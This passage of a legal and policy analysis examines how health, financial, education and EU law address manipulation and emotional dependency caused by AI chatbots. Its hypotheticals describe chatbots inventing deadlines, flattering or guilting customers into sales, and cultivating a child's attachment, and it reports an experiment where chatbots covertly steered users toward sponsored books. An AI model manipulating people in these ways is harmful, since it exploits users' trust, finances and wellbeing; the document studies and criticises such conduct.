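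The definition of therapeutic communication could help regulate dependency because it includes offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, which is most of what a companion chatbot does. A therapist can't simply hand a distressed client over to a chatbot between sessions. But the interaction must also take place in a clinical or professional setting and meet the state's definition of psychotherapy.

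A second part of the law applies to any person, including a company or a hospital. It treats as a deceptive trade practice any wording that implies a licensed therapist provides or endorses an AI system's output, or that the system provides psychotherapy. It also prohibits suggesting that conversations are as confidential as therapy. This ban limits a subtle kind of manipulation, since people confide more when they believe nobody else will find out. For hospital patients, the law therefore restores part of a protection that the chatbot law's exemption removes.

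Both parts exempt self-help, coaching, journaling, mood monitoring, safety planning and other wellness tools, as long as the tool doesn't diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. Including safety planning is surprising, because it usually means helping a suicidal person prepare for a crisis. Read literally, the exemption even lets a wellness app with the required disclaimer falsely promise the confidentiality of therapy, although general consumer law might still prohibit this.

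The law also exempts tools with FDA authorisation for delivering behavioural health interventions, but only if they too don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders. That condition makes little sense, because treating a disorder is the usual reason to seek authorisation. If the FDA cleared a chatbot for depression, a Colorado therapist might have to sit in on every session with it, but she could freely recommend an unreviewed journaling app. Vermont's 2026 law handles this better. According to Manatt Health, it lets patients use software that counts as a medical device if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it.

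### How other states restrict AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. "Ban" is too strong for Colorado, whose law restricts therapists and the claims sellers make but doesn't stop anyone from downloading an app and confiding in it. Utah isn't on the list because it regulates mental health chatbots without prohibiting them. The duties in its 2025 law, as described in Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, come closer to addressing manipulation and dependency.

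| State | Main restriction | Does it cover a hospital companion that claims to offer no therapy? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Therapists must take part in real time when AI engages in therapeutic communication | Probably not, because of the wellness exemption |
| Illinois | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Probably not |
| Maine | Therapists may use AI only for administrative or supplementary support | Only if a therapist uses it with clients |
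| Rhode Island | Therapists need written consent to use tools that simulate emotional attachment when they record or transcribe a session | No, if patients use it outside therapy |
| Vermont | Companies may not offer mental health services unless a professional provides them | Only if comforting patients counts as a mental health service |
| Utah | Suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is AI, label advertisements and not sell what users say | Possibly, if a reasonable person would expect it to help with a mental health condition |

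Rhode Island's law is the only one of these that mentions emotional attachment, but it treats attachment as something a client can consent to. Written consent at the start of therapy is weak protection against a dependency that develops over the following months, because the client can't yet know how hard it will be to stop.

Utah's law deals with manipulation for profit. A supplier may not use what someone has typed to target advertisements at them, and it must disclose any sponsorship behind a product that the chatbot promotes. Unlike HIPAA's marketing rule, these limits apply to start-ups as well as to companies that work for hospitals. Utah also offers suppliers a legal defence if they file a policy that, among other things, puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement metrics or profit. Filing is optional, but the provision is unusual because it treats the pursuit of engagement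 as something that can endanger patients.

### Does the hospital's companion escape these laws?

In Colorado, a hospital's companion chatbot mostly escapes health regulation if the hospital doesn't present it as therapy. The hospital would describe the chatbot as wellness support and state in the welcome message that it doesn't replace clinical care. The chatbot would then probably meet the exemption in the psychotherapy law, and the hospital would have made no claim that brings the chatbot under FDA oversight.

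Suppose a hospital's chatbot reassures a distressed patient the week after her discharge. She could argue that the hospital is a clinical setting and that the reassurance is therapeutic communication as the law defines it. She might be right, but the duty falls on a therapist who allows the conversation. If the hospital launched the chatbot without involving a therapist, the licensing boards would have nobody to discipline.

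The hospital's position is weaker if the chatbot's conversations include treatment. The FDA's test depends mainly on the maker's intent, but the Colorado exemption requires that the tool not actually diagnose or treat disorders. If a patient says she can't get out of bed, and the chatbot tells her she sounds depressed and starts a course of exercises for depression, that is hard to describe as wellness. A generative chatbot will sometimes do this unless its developer prevents it, so the hospital would have to check real conversations before relying on the exemption.

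The exemption is unrelated to dependency. The hospital could stop the chatbot from discussing depression and leave it just as likely to encourage dependency. Utah's definition would be harder to avoid because it covers what a reasonable person would believe as well as what the supplier claims. A patient who receives a supportive chatbot from her hospital could reasonably expect it to help with her low mood.

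### What health regulation requires of each provider

The table compares only how health regulation applies to the hospital's companion and the start-up's wellness app in Colorado. The start-up also has duties under the chatbot law, from which the hospital is exempt.

| Duty | Hospital's companion | Start-up's wellness app |
|---|---|---|
| Keep conversations confidential and secure | Met, under HIPAA | Absent |
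| Get permission before using health data in paid promotions | Met, under HIPAA | Absent |
| Avoid claiming a therapist's authority | Met in part, because wellness tools are exempt | Met in part, for the same reason |
| Prove safety and effectiveness before release | Absent, unless the maker claims to treat a condition | The same |
| Respond when a user mentions suicide | Met in part, through clinicians' general duties | Absent |
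| Notice dependency and help the user reduce it | Met in part, if a clinician follows the patient | Absent |
| Avoid pressuring users to keep talking | Absent | Absent |

The hospital's partial duties depend on clinicians being involved. A hospital that gives patients a chatbot to save clinicians' time therefore weakens the protection that justifies its exemption. Health regulation gives the start-up's customers almost no protection, so they have to rely on the chatbot law.

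Health regulators could narrow some of these gaps without new legislation. The FDA could state that a chatbot that simulates attachment isn't low risk, and it could require trials of therapy chatbots to measure dependence. Licensing boards could make clear that a clinician who recommends a companion chatbot must check how it is affecting the patient. These steps would not help a patient whose hospital sends her a companion chatbot that mentions no disease and that no clinician has recommended. To protect her, the legislature would have to change the exemption.

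## Does financial regulation reach persuasion by AI?

Financial regulation restricts manipulation more than health regulation does, because it governs how firms sell as well as how they handle data. A US bank whose chatbot invents a deadline to sell a loan breaks federal law, and a broker whose chatbot recommends a fund may not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. These rules matter because Colorado's chatbot law probably excludes a bank's customer-service chatbot. They work less well against persuasion that involves no lie or recommendation, and they offer little protection against emotional dependency unless it costs the customer money. The main federal regulator of consumer finance has also cut its enforcement sharply since 2025.

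### What GLBA covers

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act protects "nonpublic personal information", which includes account balances, what customers tell the bank, and even the fact that someone is a customer. Customers can opt out of having this information shared with unaffiliated companies, but there are wide exceptions, including one for contractors that work for the bank. A bank can therefore share customers' conversations with a chatbot supplier without offering an opt-out, although the supplier generally can't reuse them for its own purposes.

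GLBA does little to limit how the bank itself uses the data. The bank's debt chatbot could detect a payment to a funeral director and time a loan offer for that evening. If an outside insurer paid the bank to have the chatbot recommend funeral cover, GLBA wouldn't require the customer's permission as long as the bank didn't share the data. HIPAA is stricter on this point, since a hospital would need a patient's written authorisation to use her record for a similar paid promotion.

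### Unfair, deceptive or abusive acts

The conduct rules are stronger. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars companies that provide consumer financial products, and their service providers, from unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices. Each of the three has its own test:

- **Deceptive.** The company misleads consumers, or is likely to, about something that matters to their choice, and their interpretation is reasonable.
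- **Unfair.** The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.
- **Abusive.** The company materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of one of three things: the consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests.

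Suppose the debt chatbot tells a customer that it has been worrying about him, praises how hard he is trying, and offers a consolidation loan "until midnight". There is no deadline, and the loan will cost him more than his current repayment plan.

The false deadline is deceptive. The warmth and praise are harder to challenge, because the bank could argue that a compliment would not lead a reasonable customer to choose a loan. An unfairness claim is also uncertain. The extra cost is an injury, but the bank would reply that the customer could have avoided it by comparing the terms.

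The test for abusive conduct fits a chatbot's warmth best, because it doesn't require a false statement. A lender normally has no duty to look after a borrower's interests, so relying on it to do so is often unreasonable. But a chatbot that says it is on the customer's side invites that reliance. A regulator could argue that the bank used the chatbot's friendliness to gain the customer's trust and then exploited it. This seems a good argument, though a court might require evidence of more than a friendly tone. If the chatbot had been kind, truthful and merely persistent, the bank would probably have broken no rule.

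### Brokers and investment advisers

Different rules apply to investments. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a security or investment strategy, without putting their own interest first. They must disclose material facts about the recommendation, take reasonable care over it, manage conflicts of interest and have policies to ensure compliance.

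A brokerage chatbot would break this rule by steering a saver into an expensive fund because the firm earns more from it, even if the chatbot was polite. The rule is less useful in two other situations.

One possible gap is persuasion without a recommendation. A chatbot might congratulate a customer on a trade, tell her she has a gift for trading and mention that she hasn't traded all week. Whether a message counts as a recommendation depends largely on whether it is a call to action and how closely the firm tailored it to the individual. Praise that names no investment may not qualify, even if it makes her trade more.

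The duty of care concerns whether the investment suits the customer, so selling a sensible, low-cost fund could satisfy it even if a chatbot used guilt to make the sale. Separate rules on brokers' communications prohibit false or exaggerated claims, but a chatbot can use guilt without making any.

Regulation Best Interest is also designed around human salespeople. It requires firms to mitigate conflicts that give an individual employee an incentive to favour the firm, such as a commission, but a chatbot earns no commission. A firm can generally address its own conflicts by disclosing them, although it still may not put its interest first.

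Investment advisers, including companies that give advice through software, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. This duty of care and loyalty is the strongest of the US duties, and it applies throughout the relationship. An adviser must eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser would breach the duty if its chatbot flattered a client into a fund that served only the adviser. But if the adviser has disclosed the conflict properly and the advice is sound, the duty doesn't clearly restrict flattery.

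### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered much of what these duties miss. The proposal followed concern about trading apps that used points, animations and prompts to keep people trading. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), it aimed to stop firms from using predictive technology, including AI, to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investors' expense.

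The SEC's proposed rule would have required brokers and advisers to check whether the technology they used with investors took the firm's own interests into account. If it put those interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. The rule would have applied to nearly any interaction with an investor, so it would have covered a chatbot that used praise to get a customer to trade more. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, because the SEC argued that these interactions were too frequent, and the algorithms too complex, for disclosure to protect people reliably.

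The industry objected mainly to the proposal's breadth. The definition included any method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, and critics noted that an ordinary spreadsheet might qualify. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". The law firm Alston & Bird's briefing *SEC Withdraws Multiple Rule Proposals* (2025) adds that the SEC's proposals would in many cases have exposed advisers to more rule violations. Opponents also argued that existing duties already covered conflicted recommendations.

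The objection that the proposal was too broad is a good one. When an app reminds customers to save, the customers benefit, and so does a firm that earns fees on their savings. Under the proposal, the firm would have had to analyse that reminder for a conflict of interest, and some firms might have dropped it. The argument that existing duties are enough is weaker, because those duties mostly depend on the firm making a recommendation. A narrower rule could have covered only systems that a firm trains or instructs to increase trading, sales or time spent in the app.

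The SEC announced on 12 June 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal along with 13 others, and SEC (2025) records the withdrawal as of 17 June. Swan and Appelman (2025) explain in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that the commission would have to issue a new proposal and hold a new comment period to return to the subject. Regulation Best Interest, the fiduciary duty and the general rules against securities fraud remain in force.

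### An experiment on selling by chatbot

Later evidence supports the SEC's doubts about disclosure, although it concerns books, not investments. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models of early 2026.

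| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

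Chatting made little difference until the researchers instructed the model to sell. The warning and labels then lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so the labels may have had a small effect, but they clearly didn't undo the persuasion.

The models rarely made outright false claims. The tactics most closely associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A ban on deception is hard to apply when every sentence is true, although a regulator could argue that a one-sided comparison misleads by omission. The best-interest and fiduciary duties are better suited to these tactics, because a broker or adviser has to consider reasonable alternatives fairly. A bank that sells loans has no comparable federal duty.

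When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of their book, most people in every group took it, at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Until then, people in those groups had apparently valued their books about as much as the others did, so it isn't obvious that the chatbot harmed them. But a book costing about $7 is a small risk. People might be more careful with a loan, or they might defer more to a chatbot because they understand loans less well. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to financial products.

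### Who enforces the US rules?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main enforcer of the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Other banking agencies supervise smaller banks. State attorneys general can also bring cases, though they have less power over nationally chartered banks. The SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, enforce Regulation Best Interest. The SEC also enforces the fiduciary duty of advisers registered with it. Customers generally can't sue under the federal ban or Regulation Best Interest, so the protection depends heavily on active regulators.

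The CFPB has become much less active. Between February and August 2025 it issued stop-work orders, closed examinations and ended enforcement cases, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization* reports that by mid-August the bureau had dismissed 16 of the court cases it was pursuing that January and cannot bring them again, while nine were ongoing. Mayer Brown's *Regulatory Rollback and Lingering Limbo* (2026) describes how the bureau also withdrew guidance and rescinded rules under its acting director, Russell Vought.

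The CFPB's funding and staff have also fallen. Its leadership budgeted about $279.5 million for the year to September 2026, less than half its budget in any of the previous four years, and Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026) predicted less enforcement and supervision as a result. In a workforce plan, the bureau proposed keeping 50 people in an enforcement division that had 254 authorised posts in 2025. It presents these cuts as efficiency. Some of its changes are still before the courts, and Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown* notes that a federal court ordered the bureau in December 2025 to request its funding.

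In April 2025, the bureau told staff to defer more to state regulators, carry out fewer examinations and shift their attention from non-banks to banks. The bank's debt chatbot is therefore more likely to face scrutiny than the same chatbot from a finance start-up. Even so, cutting examinations seriously weakens oversight of this kind of harm, because customers who don't notice persuasion won't complain about it. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people whom the chatbot was openly trying to persuade noticed any bias. An examiner who could read the chatbot's instructions might find the problem without a complaint.

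### Britain's Consumer Duty

Britain relies on a broader standard. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under three general rules that support the duty, firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage about the Consumer Duty* (2026) describes the duty as moving "beyond compliance checklists".

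The FCA's guidance on good faith comes close to the definition of manipulation used here. One of its examples of bad faith is exploiting customers' emotions or behavioural biases to create demand for a product. A British bank whose chatbot used guilt to sell a loan could therefore breach the Consumer Duty without making a false statement or a formal recommendation. The Duty also covers everyday banking and credit, where the US has no best-interest rule. It prohibits firms from putting unreasonable barriers in the way of customers leaving, so it could apply to a chatbot that pleads with someone closing an account.

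The FCA has chosen to apply the Duty to AI rather than write new rules. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to the Latham & Watkins summary in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the guidance concentrates on the Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, and firms can expect closer supervision of their AI. In late November the regulator added expectations for AI agents, which require firms to communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*. If the book experiment is a guide, transparency will do less against persuasion than the good-faith rule.

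The FCA's board also commissioned a wider review, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which warns that AI could find out which prompts or obstacles work best on each customer and adapt them in real time. An assistant that looks neutral might be working to increase sales or engagement. This is close to the worry behind the SEC's abandoned rule, but Mills concludes that the existing framework is sound. He helped to build the Duty, so he is not a detached judge of it. He acknowledges that it will be harder to apply as AI moves from recommending to acting, because one-off consent may not be enough and customers may lose out before they notice.

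The larger gap in Britain is in who has to comply. The FCA regulates particular financial activities, and a general-purpose chatbot that discusses someone's pension may not be carrying out any of them. If it isn't, even a good FCA rule against manipulation won't apply to it. In a survey of 5,026 adults for the review, about 26% trusted tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and only around two in five correctly identified what protection they would have. Mills recommends that the FCA review these tools within three to six months.

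The Duty also depends on firms judging their own conduct honestly. Its broad standard is hard to evade by changing a chatbot's wording, but a bank may not know where encouragement becomes exploitation until the FCA tells it. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty alone, though they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA does seem to be examining how firms use AI. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned of enforcement over failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms.

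### What financial rules offer against dependency

Suppose a widow talks to her bank's chatbot for two hours every night and has stopped returning her sister's calls. The chatbot never tries to sell her anything. GLBA protects the transcripts. Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty don't apply, because nobody is recommending or managing investments. The ban on unfair practices requires substantial injury, and CFPB examiners have worked from a manual under which emotional harm doesn't ordinarily count, with exceptions such as harassment by debt collectors.

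If the chatbot later sells her an annuity she doesn't need, other rules become relevant. Her attachment would help show that she reasonably relied on the bank to act in her interests, provided the bank had encouraged that reliance. An annuity is partly an insurance product, so state insurance rules might apply instead of the federal ban. Either way, the law would respond to the sale rather than her isolation, and the usual remedies would concern her money.

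The British Duty might apply earlier. FCA guidance tells firms to pay attention to customers made vulnerable by bereavement or poor mental health, and a bank that holds logs of two-hour conversations can foresee harm to such a customer. But the FCA's approach mainly concerns financial outcomes, and applying it to loneliness would extend it considerably. Mills discusses over-reliance at some length, but he means customers losing the ability to question AI or act without it, not becoming emotionally attached to it.

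Attachment could also keep people in poor products. The widow might stay with an expensive bank because she would miss the chatbot if she left. If the chatbot begged her to stay, the FCA could treat that as an unreasonable barrier to switching. But if it said a polite goodbye and she changed her mind anyway, neither country's financial rules would give a regulator much reason to intervene.

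## Does education law protect pupils from dependency on AI?

Education law protects pupils' data much better than it protects pupils from dependency. The two main federal statutes, FERPA and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), control who may collect and share information about a child. A school chatbot can comply with both while encouraging a child to confide in it every day. Many states now require school districts to adopt AI policies, but mostly let the districts decide whether those policies mention emotional attachment. Schools also have a general duty to keep pupils safe, which probably protects them from dependency more than either statute does.

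### What FERPA and COPPA control

FERPA covers "education records", meaning records that relate directly to a pupil and are maintained by the school or someone acting for it. A chatbot's transcripts probably count if the school or its supplier stores them under the pupil's name. The U.S. Department of Education's *A Parent Guide to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2021) explains that a school must let parents inspect records within 45 days of a request. Parents can also ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading, and they get a hearing if it refuses. They can't use this process to overturn a grade or another judgement by staff.

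Schools generally need a parent's written consent to disclose identifiable records, but there is an exception for contractors. A chatbot supplier can count as a "school official" if it does work that employees would otherwise do, uses the records only for the agreed purpose, and lets the school directly control how it uses and keeps them. A school can therefore connect its pupils to a chatbot company without asking their parents. The direct control requirement covers the records but not what the chatbot tells pupils.

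COPPA covers online services that are directed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting data from them. A company must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects a child's data. Parents can review the data, have it deleted and stop further collection.

A parent's right to stop collection is the closest either statute comes to protecting children against dependency. A chatbot can't hold a conversation without collecting what the child types, so a parent who withdraws consent effectively ends the relationship. But the parent has to know about the attachment first, and the right ends when the child turns 13.

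At school, the parent may not have this power. According to the trade publication K-12 Dive, districts can still consent in place of parents if the company uses the data only for educational purposes. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes COPPA's application to school software as ambiguous.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated COPPA's requirements, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, for example for targeted advertising, and may not keep the data indefinitely. The FTC had also proposed rules for educational technology but left them out because the Department of Education was planning its own changes to FERPA.

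### A maths tutor that complies with both laws

Suppose a public school gives its eleven-year-olds a chatbot that teaches maths. The contract lets the supplier use conversations only to teach and support pupils, and the school consents under COPPA on the parents' behalf. The supplier encrypts the transcripts, shows no advertisements and deletes everything at the end of the school year.

One pupil mentions that her parents are fighting. The chatbot thanks her for trusting it, and the next afternoon it tells her it has been thinking about her and asks how things are at home. It does this every day. Within a month she is spending ten minutes on fractions and an hour talking about her family, and she has stopped having lunch with her friends.

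Neither law prohibits these conversations. Her parents could ask to see the transcripts, but the school would have up to 45 days to produce them, longer than it took her to become attached. They could also reasonably argue that a maths tutor has no educational reason to collect details of their marriage, so the school's consent wasn't valid. But the supplier could avoid that argument next year by listing emotional support among the contract's educational purposes. It would then have a clearer right to the data, and the chatbot could go on sending the same messages.

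### The FTC's abandoned limit on prompts

The FTC came close to regulating daily messages that prompt children to use a service. COPPA lets companies use "persistent identifiers", such as cookies or device numbers, without parental consent if they need them to run the service. In 2024 the agency proposed barring companies that rely on this exception from using the data to contact a particular child "in connection with processes that encourage or prompt use" of the service. Supporters argued that such techniques exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities.

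Most commenters who addressed the proposal opposed it, and some gave examples from education, such as homework reminders and notifications about language lessons. The FTC agreed that the proposal was too broad and dropped it. It said it shared the concern about techniques that keep children online, and that it might pursue harmful cases under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices.

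The objection was a good one. A message that an essay is due tomorrow and a message that the chatbot feels lonely both prompt a child to open the app, and both may use the same data. It is hard to separate them with a privacy rule, but easier with a rule about what a chatbot may say. The proposal would also have let companies send prompts once they had consent, so it probably would not have helped the eleven-year-old, whose school had consented for her.

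### Which rules on AI in schools are binding?

*AI in K-12 Education* (Ortiz, 2026), a briefing for New Mexico's legislature, reports that 24 states enacted laws or resolutions on AI in education between the start of 2025 and May 2026, and that more than 35 had published guidance by then. Guidance usually creates no legal duty. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the guidance in Delaware and Mississippi is not legally binding, while Ohio and Tennessee require each district to write its own policy.

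Ohio's model policy recommends that districts address privacy, supplier agreements and student assessments, among other subjects (News From The States). FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes an Idaho law under which the state will write a framework on subjects such as privacy, procurement and academic integrity, and districts must adopt matching policies. Williams Mullen's *Virginia To Establish Guidance for Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Virginia.

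Oklahoma's 2026 law requires AI tools to be age-appropriate, lets parents opt out, and requires teachers to review anything AI produces before they use it in the classroom, according to Kiowa County Press' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. Read strictly, the review requirement would rule out live chatbots, because no teacher can approve each reply before a pupil sees it, but legislators probably had worksheets and lesson plans in mind.

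At the federal level, the U.S. Department of Education told schools in a July 2025 letter that they may spend existing grants on AI if they follow each programme's rules. Dowd's *Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds to Improve Education Outcomes* lists the letter's principles: AI should be educator-led, ethical, accessible, transparent and protective of data. In 2026 the Surgeon General's office issued a warning on the harms of screen use that also covers children's interactions with chatbots.

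| Measure | Is it binding? | Could it restrict the clingy maths tutor? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal letter on grants (2025) | No, though grant rules and privacy law are | Not directly, because "ethical" is only a principle |
| Surgeon General's warning (2026) | No | No, though it may persuade parents and schools |
| Ohio's law | Yes, districts had to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026 | Only if a district chooses to address attachment |
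| Idaho's and Virginia's laws (2026) | Yes, district policies must follow the state's framework or guidance | Only if the state or the district addresses attachment |
| Oklahoma's law (2026) | Yes | Possibly, if a tool that encourages dependence is not "age-appropriate" |

New federal proposals also focus on data. Education Week (2025) reported on a bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would create a "Golden Seal of Excellence in Student Data Privacy" for schools with strong parental consent systems.

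### Duties to keep pupils safe

Schools have some duties that don't depend on data. Staff must report suspected child abuse, and state negligence law generally requires schools to supervise pupils with reasonable care. If a teacher saw the eleven-year-old withdrawing from her friends and knew why, doing nothing could breach the duty of reasonable care. But public schools often have some immunity from lawsuits, and a family would have to show that the school could have foreseen the harm.

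Teachers may also not know what to look for. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, found that only 11% of teachers had received training on how to respond when AI use seems to be harming a pupil.

Another federal statute, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, gives parents a say before schools survey children about sensitive subjects such as mental health. It would probably apply if the chatbot gave every pupil a depression questionnaire. It's much less clear that asking one child how things are at home counts as a survey.

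### How many pupils confide in AI?

In the summer of 2025, Laird and colleagues surveyed 1,030 American pupils in grades 9 to 12, mostly aged 14 to 18. They found that 42% said they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year. The same share said they or a friend had used it for mental health support, and 19% said they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI. These figures overstate individual use, since several pupils could have reported the same friend's use.

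Surveys that ask respondents only about themselves give lower numbers. eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (2026) reports that in a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents, 12% of teenagers had used AI for emotional support. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) covers the survey in which nearly a fifth of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and reports that 63% of those who had asked told nobody. Parents' rights to inspect records or withdraw consent are unlikely to help these children, because parents who don't know about the chatbot use have no reason to use those rights.

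The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school pupils and found that nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, a much higher figure than Pew's. Somewhat more than one in ten talked to AI for companionship. The first figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Pew's, because a pupil who asked for help with an essay while stressed might count towards it but not in Pew's survey. The charity's sample came from schools enrolled in its own programmes, which may not be typical.

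Pupils who used AI for emotional support had poorer mental health and were lonelier. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the charity's head of research says the data can't show whether AI use contributes to distress or whether distressed pupils turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggests both may happen.

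Among pupils who talk to AI for personal reasons, 31% told Laird and colleagues that they do so with a device, tool or software from their school. That includes pupils who open ChatGPT on a school laptop, so the figure doesn't show how many schools supply the chatbot itself. According to Whiteboard Advisors' *State Policymakers Move to Regulate AI Chatbots, Companions* (2026), Securly analysed 1.2 million AI conversations on school-issued devices and reported serious wellness concerns. Securly sells student-safety services to schools, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems.

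Laird and colleagues also found that about 60% of pupils who reported many uses of AI at school said that they or a friend had used AI for companionship, compared with about a quarter of pupils who reported few or none. Using AI in lessons might make pupils more comfortable confiding in it. Or pupils who are keen on AI might notice more of it at school and have friends who share their interest.

In a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, cited by NPR, nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. If a child gives a false age to a general-purpose chatbot, the company may not know that it is collecting a young child's data, so COPPA may not apply.

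### Chatbots that schools buy for emotional support

Some school districts offer pupils AI for emotional support, often because they have too few counsellors. One example is Sonny, a text-message service from the start-up Sonar Mental Health. The AI suggests replies, and the company's staff monitor the conversations and can change what the pupil receives.

Staff who read the messages are a safeguard, especially when a pupil mentions suicide. They could also notice that a pupil has texted every night for six weeks, but whether they act on this depends on their instructions. A company that needs a district to renew its contract may see frequent use as a sign of success. Human involvement could also strengthen a pupil's attachment, though that may be good for her if staff use it to introduce her to a school counsellor.

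The evidence for services like this seems to come mainly from the companies that sell them and the schools that buy them. The randomised trial of Therabot involved only adults. Before renewing a contract, a district could ask for better evidence, including evidence on whether pupils who use the service talk to adults and friends more or less than they did before.

### Would a conditional exemption protect pupils?

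Older federal rules come closer to covering only privacy in education than in the other two sectors. Banks face a ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and makers of therapy chatbots may need FDA authorisation. But no federal agency reviews educational software for safety before schools buy it, and no federal education rule limits how a chatbot may win a pupil's trust. Adults at school do see the same children every day, however, and an attentive teacher may notice a problem long before a bank or hospital would.

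A conditional exemption suits this sector because education law has little to replace the duties a chatbot law would impose. Colorado's exemption can cover an ordinary program that teaches fractions, but not an AI tutor designed to act as a confidant.

Even a well-written condition on an exemption wouldn't protect every pupil. It would have no effect in a state with no chatbot law, because there is no exemption to limit. It also wouldn't help an 18-year-old still in school if the duty on emotional dependence protects only minors, as in Colorado.

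Districts could protect these pupils through their contracts with suppliers, without new legislation. A contract could prohibit the chatbot from claiming to miss a pupil or starting personal conversations, and require the supplier to tell a counsellor when a pupil's use rises sharply. Small districts may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, so states that already write model policies or procurement rules could draft them for every district.

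## Does European law leave the same gap?

European law leaves a narrower gap than Colorado's, and exemptions cause little of it. The EU AI Act bans harmful manipulation in every sector, so a hospital, bank or school must obey the ban as the start-up does. But the ban applies only where significant harm is likely, which leaves out much of the pressure and gradual attachment that researchers have measured. One sentence about the Act's scope may also exempt some products from the ban, and in 2026 the European Parliament voted for a change that would have added medical devices to those products.

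### What the manipulation ban covers

Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that violates it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban on manipulation to apply. Someone must market, launch or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or the effect must be to distort people's behaviour materially. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

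Despite the word "purposefully," the EU ban applies even if nobody meant to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis from a privacy think tank. The Texas ban, by contrast, depends on the developer's intention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025 and not binding on courts, extend the EU ban to systems that learned manipulative tactics in training. So if a companion app's model has learned that guilt keeps people talking, the company can't defend itself simply by saying it never intended that.

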